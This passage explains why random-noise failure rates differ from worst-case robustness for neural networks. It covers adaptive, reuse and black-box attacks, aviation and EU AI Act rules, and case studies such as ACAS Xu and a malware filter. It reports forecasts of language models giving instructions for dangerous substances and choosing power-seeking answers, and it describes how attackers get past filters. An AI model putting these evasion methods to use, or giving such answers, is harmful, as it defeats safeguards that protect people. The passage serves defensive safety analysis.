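Even a small doubt about the input model can affect the overall probability of failure more than the rate calculated from that model. Suppose a developer is 99.9% sure of the model, and the network fails once in a billion images if the model is right and once in a hundred if it is wrong. The overall probability of failure on an image is then about one in 100,000, almost entirely because the model might be wrong. Drawing another billion samples from the same model would hardly change this figure, but recordings from the road might.

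## Threats between pure chance and a fully informed attacker

A vandal who throws paint at road signs wants to cause trouble but knows nothing about the networks that read them. Route-planning software has no hostile intent, but if it searches millions of routes for the one a network rates best, it may well select one the network rates wrongly. To judge whether a failure probability is enough, it is therefore better to ask whether the inputs depend on where the network fails than whether anyone intends harm.

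### The dependence test

Inputs pass the test if they would still come from the same distribution after the network was replaced with one that fails on different inputs. Such inputs do not depend on the network's failures. Camera noise passes because it varies with the brightness of the scene but not with the network that reads the image.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. The defender can collect samples from it, measure how often the network fails on them and use them for training. If the procedure depends on the network's parameters, however, there is no fixed distribution to sample, because changing the network changes the attacks. The failure rate on the old attacks may then be a poor measure of the new network's robustness.

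The order of moves therefore matters. Some published defences were designed to detect adversarial examples by their statistical traces. This can work if the attacker must commit to a method before the defender builds the detector, but researchers broke many of these detectors with attacks designed to get past them. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish reactive defences, which respond to attacks already in use, from proactive ones, which must anticipate them. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adjusting.

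Passing the test means that a failure probability exists, but that probability may be high, and random noise may not give a good estimate of it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who cannot inspect their target and search for failures in a similar network. If the two networks are similar enough, many of the same inputs also fool the target. The attacker's inputs would stay the same if the defender installed another network, so they have a distribution, but the target may fail on most of them. Testing the target with camera noise would not reveal this high failure rate.

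### Repeated random trials

The 3/*n* rule started from the probability that *N* independent inputs cause no failure, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> if each fails with probability *p*. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N\;\approx\;1-e^{-pN}.$$

For *p* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, this gives:

| Number of trials | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
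| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

The same formula gives the risk from sensor noise and from an attacker who adds random noise, based on the violation rate and the number of trials. With sensor noise, the number of trials depends on how much people use the system. A camera that takes 30 images per second reaches a million trials in just over nine hours. An attacker decides how often to try, unless the defender sets a limit. With a limit of 100 attempts per account, the probability of success from one account is 0.01%, but an attacker with 10,000 accounts can make a million attempts, which raises the probability to 63%.

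If the failure probability varies between inputs, the formula becomes 1 − ∏(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability for input *i*. Two networks with the same average failure rate can then differ in how easily an attacker succeeds. Suppose one network fails on one in a million random perturbations of every image, while another fails on every perturbation of one image in a million and never on any other image. If every image is new, the risk from noise is the same for both. But an attacker who has to alter one particular image and makes a million random attempts has a 63% chance of success against the first network and a one-in-a-million chance against the second.

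### Reusing a failure

An attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can save it and use it again. The next attempt is certain to succeed if the network always gives the same output for the same input and the saved input reaches the network unchanged. With sensor noise, the probability that the next image causes a failure is still one in a million, even after an earlier image has caused one.

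MITRE describes attackers who check an attack once, perhaps on an offline copy, and then use it against many devices that run the same network. Suppose the network fails on one in a million random inputs, and an attacker tries a million random inputs on a copy. If they find one that causes a failure, they send it to 1,000 devices. The expected number of device failures is about 632, compared with 0.001 if each device received a random input instead.

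The risk from reuse depends on the probability that someone finds a failure before the developer repairs it, and on how often they can use it. A low violation rate still helps, because it makes the first failure harder to find by random search. If attackers make *N* random attempts in total and the developer accepts a 1% chance that they find a failure, the violation rate must be at most about 0.01/*N*. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by plain sampling takes about 300*N* draws without a failure, which is 300 times as many as all the attackers make together. The developer could instead use a method such as multi-level splitting, but its guarantee is weaker.

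Reusing an adversarial image is less reliable if it has to pass through a camera, because noise and compression change it each time. The attacker then needs an image whose slightly different versions also make the network fail.

### Adapting to the network's answers

Many attackers cannot see a network's parameters but can submit inputs, observe the answers and use them to choose the next input. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used a counting argument to limit how much earlier results can mislead an analyst who keeps reusing the same data. The same argument limits how much an attacker can gain from a few answers:

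1. An attacker who receives *k* yes-or-no answers can see at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different sequences of answers.
2. The attacker's strategy leads to one final input for each sequence. The attacker could write down all these inputs in advance, without any knowledge of the network.
3. If each input on this list causes a failure with probability at most *p*, the probability that the list contains any failure is at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>*p*.
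4. The answers only determine which input on the list the attacker submits, so the probability of success is also at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>*p*.

For *p* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, the limit is about 0.1% after ten answers, but after 20 it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Halving the violation rate offsets only one more answer. Even at a rate of 10<sup>−109</sup>, the stopping threshold that Webb and colleagues used, this argument guarantees no protection after 363 yes-or-no answers. If the network returns a 32-bit score instead, the guarantee is gone after 12.

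These figures are limits on what an attacker could achieve, and real attacks may need many more answers. Step 3 also assumes that the attacker starts with no useful guesses, which is false for someone who has already searched a similar network.

Researchers have proved how much adaptation helps against a simpler kind of system, the linear sketch. A linear sketch compresses a vector of *n* numbers into *k* numbers by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. Someone who sees only the compressed version can still estimate the vector's length (its norm). Some vectors of different lengths have the same compressed version, so some estimates must be wrong. Even so, if the inputs are chosen independently of the matrix, a good random matrix gives accurate estimates for a number of queries that grows exponentially with *k*.

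Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved that an adaptive attacker needs only *k*² queries, up to constant and logarithmic factors, to force many errors. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to a signal, checks how the answers correlate with the noise, and adjusts the noise for the next round. With probability at least 90%, the share of wrong answers in one of the rounds can be made arbitrarily close to half. The result holds for every fixed matrix, provided that *n* is more than 40 times *k*, even if the system answering the queries has unlimited computing power, knows the attack and changes its method after every answer.

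Known defences that add randomness to the answers, so that each reveals less about the matrix, also last for about *k*² queries. Cohen and Stemmer therefore settled how long such a defence can last at a fixed level of accuracy. They did not study neural networks, but their result shows that a system can be reliable on an enormous number of independent inputs and still fail after a modest number of adaptive ones.

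For sketches, *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) describes two kinds of guarantee that resemble the two robustness claims. Under a "for each" guarantee, a randomly chosen matrix very probably works for any one input fixed in advance. Under a "for all" guarantee, the same matrix works for every input at once. Only the "for all" guarantee holds against an attacker who adapts, and its limits on the error are much weaker. Hardt and Woodruff's own attack draws every query from a Gaussian distribution. A defender who examined the queries one at a time might see only noise, because the attack works through the way each round depends on earlier answers.

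The evidence on adaptive attacks against image classifiers is experimental. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers have reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In its own tests on commercial cloud services, such attacks were less effective than published results suggest, which it attributes to common mistakes in measuring them. The relevant quantity is the highest success rate any attacker can achieve within the query limit. Known attacks give only a lower bound on this rate, and a worst-case certificate gives an upper bound.

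### Complete knowledge of the network

An attacker who knows the parameters needs neither luck nor answers from the system under attack, so the relevant quantity is adversarial robustness.

The table below compares the cases for an image with a violation rate of one in a million. Each attacker submits 1,000 inputs after the preparation shown. The row for ten answers uses the limit from the counting argument and assumes the attacker submits the same final input each time.

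| Source of the inputs | Preparation | Expected failures in 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | None | 0.001 |
| Random attacker | None | 0.001 |
| Attacker who adapts | Ten yes-or-no answers | At most about 1 |
| Attacker who reuses failures | A million random attempts on a copy | About 632 |
| Attacker who knows the network | A search that uses the parameters | 1,000 if the search succeeds |

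### Selection without an attacker

An optimizer can select a network's errors without anyone intending it. Suppose a network predicts how long each route will take, and its prediction is far too short for one route in a million. A driver who picks a route at random will almost certainly get a sound prediction, but a planner that compares a million random routes and picks the one with the shortest predicted time has a 63% chance of picking a mispredicted route, by the repeated-trials formula. Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial robustness as part of a broader phenomenon, Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

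Machine-learning research provides a documented example. Developers are supposed to test a network on data that played no part in building it. But as Dwork and colleagues explain, developers often test many versions on the same data and keep the best, and competitors in the ImageNet contest reused its test set many times. If 1,000 networks all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on a test set of 1,000 images, the best will typically score about 93% by luck alone.

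Dwork and colleagues also describe a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He selected the variables that seemed most closely related to an outcome, then fitted a model to the same data. The model appeared to explain the outcome, although no real relationship existed.

A fresh sample, collected after the selection, gives an unbiased estimate for the selected network. The planner is harder to evaluate because it selects a new route each time. Its developers need the error rate on the routes it selects, not on random ones. This rate can rise as the planner gets better at searching, even if the network stays the same, and it approaches the worst case for a very thorough planner.

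Feedback can also make inputs depend on a system's outputs. Hardt and Woodruff give the example of a grocery store that estimates its best-selling products from a compressed record of transactions. The store changes its stock based on the estimate, which affects later sales and therefore the data used for the next estimate. Hardt and Woodruff argue that such correlations are hard to rule out in realistic settings, even without an adversary.

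A network that steers a car affects its own inputs in the same way. Suppose it makes an error on 0.1% of images taken from the middle of the lane, and each error moves the car towards the edge. Its training data contain few images from there, so it errs on 90% of them, but a correct output returns the car to the middle. If *q* is the long-run share of images taken at the edge, then

$$q=0.001\,(1-q)+0.9\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx 0.0099.$$

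Every error puts the car at the edge for the next image, so *q* is also the long-run error rate. It is about 1%, ten times the rate a test on images from the middle of the lane would give.

When a network steers a car, its failures affect which images it sees next, but nothing searches for images that make it fail. Testers can therefore still express the risk as a probability, as long as they let the network steer, in a simulator or on a test track, and measure its errors on the resulting images. They have to repeat the test for each new version of the network, because it will steer the car into different positions.

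### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for evidence of adversarial examples. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or in which an attacker had calculated gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a cybersecurity company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, they found decades-old tricks that still worked.

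This evidence has gaps because victims may never notice a successful attack, and the 9,000 pages include only those that made the detector uncertain. An attacker who used gradients could try to make a page that the detector confidently accepts, and the sample would exclude it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

MITRE's more recent ratings show a similar pattern. *Updates* (2025) introduced these ratings, which describe the evidence behind each type of attack. "Realized" means that someone has used the attack in a real incident, and "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system. In July 2026, MITRE rated manual changes to inputs, including by trial and error, as realized. It rated systematic optimization as only demonstrated, whether the attacker knows the network, can only query it or uses a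 similar one. The AI Incident Database had grown to 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but this total covers all kinds of harm and doesn't show how many involved such attacks.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some of the well-known "real-world" attacks on working systems, and that it is unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

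Apruzzese and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort. Researchers usually measure that effort only by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the time people spent.

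Deployed systems also make it harder for an attacker to learn from queries. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, the first of which are meant to block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries. The final decision combines several layers and is not immediate. An attacker therefore gets fewer and less informative answers than in most experiments.

Real attackers still differ from sensor noise. Those who work by trial and error keep what succeeds, so their inputs depend on the network's failures even if they never calculate a gradient. Their pages also differed from the training data in ways that neither pixel noise nor a small norm ball describes. The absence of gradient attacks may mean only that simpler methods still work. Attackers have a reason to switch if defenders block those methods or if software makes a systematic search easier.

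### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The developer of a language model, a network that generates text, might test it on 1,000 queries before releasing it to users who send billions. If no test query causes a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, 90,000 queries would produce about 270 failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the *elicitation probability* of each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a single answer would, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query that they refuse most of the time. The paper then forecasts how high this probability will be for the worst queries in a much larger set.

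Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n)\;\approx\;C\,n^{-c},$$

where *C* and *c* are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. The value of −ln *Q* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in *n*, one query in 10,000 will reach 4.6% and one in 100,000 will reach 13%.

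Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

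Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer if each query is sent once. This probability is given by the repeated-trials formula with a different *p*<sub>*i*</sub> for each query. From 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. The forecasts are useful for spotting a risk that a test has missed, but they are not guarantees, because they rely on the assumed shape of the tail and were checked only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

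The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues gave a model various instructions for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek more power. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

The queries about dangerous substances were hostile, but another language model wrote them from a fixed prompt without seeing the target's responses. They therefore pass the dependence test, and a probability describes the risk from sending each of them once. The highest elicitation probability matters more for an attacker who can reuse queries. If the best query has a 13% chance of success, sending it 20 times has a 94% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

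Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt their queries to the model, though they acknowledge that real ones may. They also discuss searching for failures directly, which can miss failures by looking in the wrong place or find failures too rare to occur in practice. The second problem disappears if attackers are searching too, because an attacker can find a query that ordinary users would never send and send it repeatedly.

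## How safety and security rules choose between the two guarantees

Engineers distinguished accidents from attacks long before they were asked to certify neural networks. They limit how often a dangerous failure may happen by accident, and they guard against attacks by finding weaknesses an intruder could exploit and removing them or making them harder to use.

### Failure rates for accidents

A safety function is the part of a system that prevents or limits harm, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the probability that it fails when needed, as a manual by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, explains. If it has to act more often, the level depends on the failure rate per hour.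 Engineers Ireland, a professional body, gives these ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
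| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

An error rate that looks tiny for one image can be far too high for an hour of driving. The car camera in the earlier example takes 30 images per second, so one misclassification in a billion images is about 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> errors per hour. If every error were dangerous, that rate would be ten times too high even for SIL 1. To reach SIL 4, the network could misclassify at most about one image in 10 trillion, and by the 3/*n* rule a tester would need more than 30 trillion draws without a failure to show that it met this limit.

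In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on the harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for manufacturers of large aircraft, limits the average probability of a failure that significantly reduces safety margins to about 10<sup>−5</sup> per flight hour. The limit is about 10<sup>−7</sup> if a few people could be seriously hurt or killed, and about 10<sup>−9</sup> for a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft. The average covers all aircraft of one type over their whole working lives. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure with a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> has about a 9% chance of happening at least once.

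The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of one in a billion. The overall goal is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

The FAA tells manufacturers that, as well as meeting the numerical limit, they should assume any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely this is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. It treats several failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. It also says a calculation alone is generally not enough for catastrophic failures, because the inputs and methods are uncertain. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to justify a design in which one wrong output from a network could destroy the aircraft,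 even with an estimated violation rate of one in a trillion.

Misclassifications also fit awkwardly into this scheme. In the FAA's terms, a failure stops a component from working as intended, while a mistake in its design is an error. A misclassification is more like an error, because a network that misclassifies an image will do so every time, like a program with a bug. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The process must be stricter when the possible harm is greater.

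Supporters of failure probabilities can reply that wrong outputs still occur at some rate, because the inputs vary. But that rate can change when the aircraft flies to a new region, even if nothing on board has changed.

### Why aviation assesses attacks separately

The FAA's analysis covers external events such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but explicitly excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, explains in its announcement of *ED-203A "Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations"* (2018) that security has separate guidance because existing safety processes had not had to consider intentional disruption.

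The arithmetic behind the safety targets is unreliable for attacks. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both fail within the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is rare enough even for a catastrophic outcome. But an attacker who knows how to disable each sensor can disable both at once. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to future attacks, because a weakness that nobody has used in 20 years can become dangerous on the day someone publishes it.

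Aviation authorities therefore use a different process for "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes tampering with an aircraft's computers, networks or data. The main standard is DO-326A in the United States and its equivalent ED-202A in Europe. In *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises both as acceptable ways to comply with its rules. EUROCAE has since replaced ED-202A with *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), which mainly clarifies the process and how to analyse changes to an aircraft.

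In outline, the manufacturer has to:

1. identify the systems and data that need protection, and the assumptions about their surroundings;
2. identify the paths by which an attacker could reach them;
3. assess how a successful attack would affect safety;
4. judge how difficult the attack would be with the existing protection;
5. combine severity and difficulty into a level of risk, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable.

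The aircraft's systems should have no identifiable vulnerabilities, or none that anyone can exploit to cause an unacceptable effect. Where necessary, EASA expects security tests from a potential adversary's point of view. The manufacturer also has to assess new threats after the aircraft enters service, whereas a proof or a failure rate for a fixed network doesn't need revising just because someone invents a new attack.

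Like the worst-case claim, this process does not use a distribution of random inputs. It is weaker because whether a vulnerability can be identified depends on who looks for it and how hard, and because the difficulty of an attack is a judgement. A worst-case certificate can make part of that judgement unnecessary by proving that one attack path, changing the input within the perturbation set, cannot produce the wrong output. The certificate does not cover an attacker who replaces the network's software.

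### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for AI systems in many industries. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide university admissions or form part of a medical device. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which providers may achieve with backup systems or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples.

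Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that "robustness" in the Act means protection against unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" means protection against deliberate ones. What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore belongs mostly under cybersecurity. A provider would be wrong to offer tests with random noise as evidence of cybersecurity.

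The wording seems stricter for accidents, because systems have to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have more control over their own systems than over attackers. The difference may be small in practice, because other parts of the Act allow acceptable risk to remain in both cases and take the current state of the technology into account. Article 15 itself doesn't set a failure probability for accidents or require proof of robustness to attacks.

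It also leaves providers considerable freedom in how they measure robustness. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some accuracy measures than under others. The noise scores in PRBench, for example, leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and official guidelines to settle how robustness should be measured.

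They also find a conflict with the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which uses "cybersecurity" to cover accidental as well as deliberate threats to computer systems. The two laws therefore use the word for different threats, although they are meant to work together. A certificate under the earlier law can count as evidence that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, refers to delays in preparing the technical standards and sets two dates:

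- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education, employment or law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

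The Act lists aircraft and cars among the products that have their own safety legislation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's version of *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to those products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the amended aviation law requires officials to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new rules about AI safety components. The Act's separation of errors from attacks may therefore reach aircraft through aviation rules, which already have their own separation.

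### From a network's failure rate to a system's

Article 15 applies to whole systems, but most of the evidence about robustness concerns networks on their own. Nolte and colleagues think providers have to assess the components individually and then combine the results. For accidents, Zhao proposes a way to do this:

1. Choose a measure of reliability for the whole system and an acceptable limit. For a car, the measure might be dangerous failures per hour or deaths per mile.
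2. Work out which wrong outputs from the network would make the system fail, given its backups and cross-checks. These outputs define the error set, and the system's specification determines how large the perturbations may be.
3. Estimate the operational profile and the network's violation rate under each of the conditions in it.
4. Combine these rates in a model of the system, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the final figure.

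A network's overall failure rate per image is the average of its rates in each condition, weighted by how common the condition is. Turning this into a failure rate for the whole system can be much harder. Suppose a car's network sometimes detects an obstacle where there is none. The weather is clear for 80% of the images, rainy for 15% and foggy for 5%. The network makes this error on one image in a million in clear weather, one in 100,000 in rain and one in 10,000 in fog. Its overall rate is therefore 7.3 errors per million images, but the car makes an emergency stop only after three such errors in a row.

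| Assumption about the errors | False emergency stops |
|---|---|
| Independent, with the same average rate in all weather | One in 24 billion hours |
| Independent, with a different rate in each kind of weather | One in 185 million hours |
| As above, but one error in 1,000 persists for the next two images | One in 1,300 hours |

The first figure, which cubes the average error rate, is too low because three errors in a row are much more likely in fog. The correct calculation, in the second row, cubes the rate for each condition and then averages the results. The third row adds a small share of lasting errors, perhaps from dirt on the lens, which cause almost all of its false stops. The network's failure rate per image is the same in all three rows.

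Uncertainty also adds up across conditions. If a tester has a 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate in each of the three kinds of weather, all three limits hold together with at least 85% confidence. To guarantee 95% overall, the tester can use 98.3% for each. After *n* draws without a failure in each condition, each upper limit is then about 4.1/*n* instead of 3/*n*. These limits still do not account for errors in the estimated shares of fog and rain, or in the estimate of how often errors persist.

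Zhao acknowledges that a rigorous method for the whole procedure is still an open problem. Researchers have tried to include a network's failure probability in a safety argument, but engineers have to model each system's design and dependencies case by case. Zhao also calls for an end-to-end demonstration on a real application. Until there is one, a low violation rate is useful evidence about a component, but using it to infer that a whole car or aircraft is safe is largely untested.

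### A collision-avoidance network with noisy sensors

A worst-case proof can avoid much of this difficulty when the network is small. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and the best verifiers can now settle every ACAS Xu competition task within minutes.

The threat here is sensor error, and the claim needed is that such errors rarely lead to dangerous advice. It is a probabilistic claim, but an engineer can support it with a worst-case proof:

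1. Choose a safety property and the range of true situations in which it should hold. With five inputs, this range is a five-dimensional box.
2. For each input *j*, choose a margin *e*<sub>*j*</sub> that the sensor error will almost never exceed.
3. Enlarge the box by these margins on every side.
4. Prove that the property holds for every input in the enlarged box.

If the true situation lies in the original box and no error exceeds its margin, the network's input lies in the enlarged box and the advice meets the property. The probability of a violation is therefore at most

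$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Pr\big(|\text{error}_j|>e_j\big).$$

This limit holds regardless of how the five errors depend on one another or how they are distributed within the margins. If each error is Gaussian and each margin is eight standard deviations, the limit is about 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per reading. With one reading per second, this gives about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per hour, well below the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. A tester would need about 10 trillion draws to show a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour by plain sampling.

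The weak point is the tail of the sensor errors, because nobody can record enough readings to confirm that errors of eight standard deviations are as rare as a Gaussian predicts, and real sensors can have long tails. A check that rejects readings outside the margins would help if the aircraft stays safe without those readings. The engineer's task is still simpler than estimating a violation rate, which requires the joint distribution of all five errors.

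Wide margins also make it more likely that the enlarged box contains a real failure. About a quarter of the ACAS Xu competition tasks ended with a failure rather than a proof. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, describes another collision-avoidance network that researchers checked in six critical scenarios, also with mixed results. When a check finds a failure, the developer can retrain the network, improve the sensors to reduce the margins, or estimate how often the failure would occur.

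A successful proof covers only the listed properties. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so the proofs do not show that two aircraft will stay apart during a whole encounter. They do cover an attacker who shifts the readings slightly, within the margins. But an attacker who transmits the position of an aircraft that does not exist could place it anywhere, and the network might give correct advice for avoiding it, so that threat belongs in the security assessment.

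### A parking system exposed to weather and tampering

Bellotti and colleagues tested a network that parks a simulated Audi. The network receives distance measurements from 61 laser beams around the car, along with signals from the vehicle, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and gear direction. Each decision uses the last five sets of measurements. The network parks successfully in 96% of attempts.

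Bellotti and colleagues chose three situations in which the car could easily hit another vehicle. For each, they defined two dangerous actions, such as accelerating hard to the left. They used the verifier Marabou to check that the network took neither action when the measurements contained no noise. They then added random noise and ran 1,000 checks for each action and noise level. With Gaussian noise, the network accelerated hard to the left in up to 11% of the checks.

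This experiment used a formal verifier, but its result is a frequency, not a worst-case guarantee. Proofs over ranges of inputs were left for future work. A failure rate of 11% in 1,000 random checks means the true rate under this noise model is probably between 9% and 13%. Even zero failures would have shown only that the true rate was probably below about 0.3%.

For weather, the evidence should show a low rate of dangerous actions per parking manoeuvre. It should come from recordings in rain, snow and fog, with a separate rate for each, and from tests in which the network's actions affect its later measurements. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that altering randomly chosen beams can represent rain, but real rain affects many beams at once and persists from one measurement to the next. Their tests at different noise levels measure how the network reacts to bad data, but not how often it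 will receive such data on the road.

They also found that the network often kept the car still when the noise was strong. This is helpful in a storm, because the car can ask the driver to take over. But someone who wants to block a car park could exploit the same fail-safe response, since they would only have to disturb the sensors enough to make every car stop.

Tampering calls for a guarantee that no manipulation within the attacker's reach causes a dangerous action. Suppose an attacker can put a small object near the car that changes three neighbouring beams in any way. There are 61 such groups of beams. For each group, in one parking situation, a developer could use a verifier to try to prove that no values of the three beams across the five sets of measurements lead to a dangerous action. Each proof would have 15 free inputs. If each took two minutes, all 61 would take about two hours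 on one computer. If the attacker could choose any three beams, there would be 35,990 groups, and the proofs would take 50 days at the same speed.

These proofs would also cover random disturbances of the same three beams, but not rain that affects all 61. They would not cover other parking situations, an attacker who blinds the whole sensor, or one who breaks into the car's software. Ultrasonic sensors could provide a second check, which is very useful if the two types of sensor fail independently in bad weather. The developer has to show that deceiving both is difficult if the second check is meant to protect against an attacker.

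### A malware or content filter

A malware filter can block a harmless file or let a harmful one through, and these mistakes call for different guarantees.

Most people who send harmless files do not look for ones that the filter will block, so false alarms pass the dependence test. The claim needed is therefore a low false-alarm rate, which can be supported by testing a large sample of recent harmless files. If the filter checks 100 million harmless files a day and wrongly blocks one in a million, staff have to deal with about 100 false alarms a day. The measured rate can become outdated when people start using new software, and it does not cover someone who provokes false alarms so that a frustrated administrator switches the filter off.

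Malware authors look for files that get past the filter. They can test a file on a copy of the filter, change the file and try again. The guarantee must therefore be that no working malware can pass. Nobody can prove this at present, because no usable formula describes all harmful files, and an attacker can write a completely new one.

A developer can still prove narrower claims, for example that adding up to 1,000 bytes to the end of a known malicious file never changes the filter's decision. Such a proof would rule out one easy way to evade the filter. For other methods, the best evidence comes from skilled testers who know how the filter works and have a realistic amount of time. If 50 independent attempts fail, the success rate for similar attempts is probably below 6%. This limit does not apply to an attacker who is more skilled or has learned from the first 50 attempts.

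The rest of the system therefore has to limit the harm when a file gets past the filter. It can restrict what new programs may do, limit how often one person can query the filter, and let staff block the file everywhere before its author can reuse it widely.

EU law now takes a similar approach to some image and video generators. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited providers from selling systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The EU lists content filters as one possible safeguard. The safeguards must match the state of the art and prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even if users try foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical changes. Providers must also respond when they observe or receive reports of someone bypassing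 the safeguards.

This standard concerns how likely harmful output is when some users are deliberately trying to defeat the filter. It requires neither a proof that no harmful output exists nor a failure rate for ordinary requests. Testers can estimate the likelihood for known methods of defeating the filter, but they have to repeat the tests as users find new ones.
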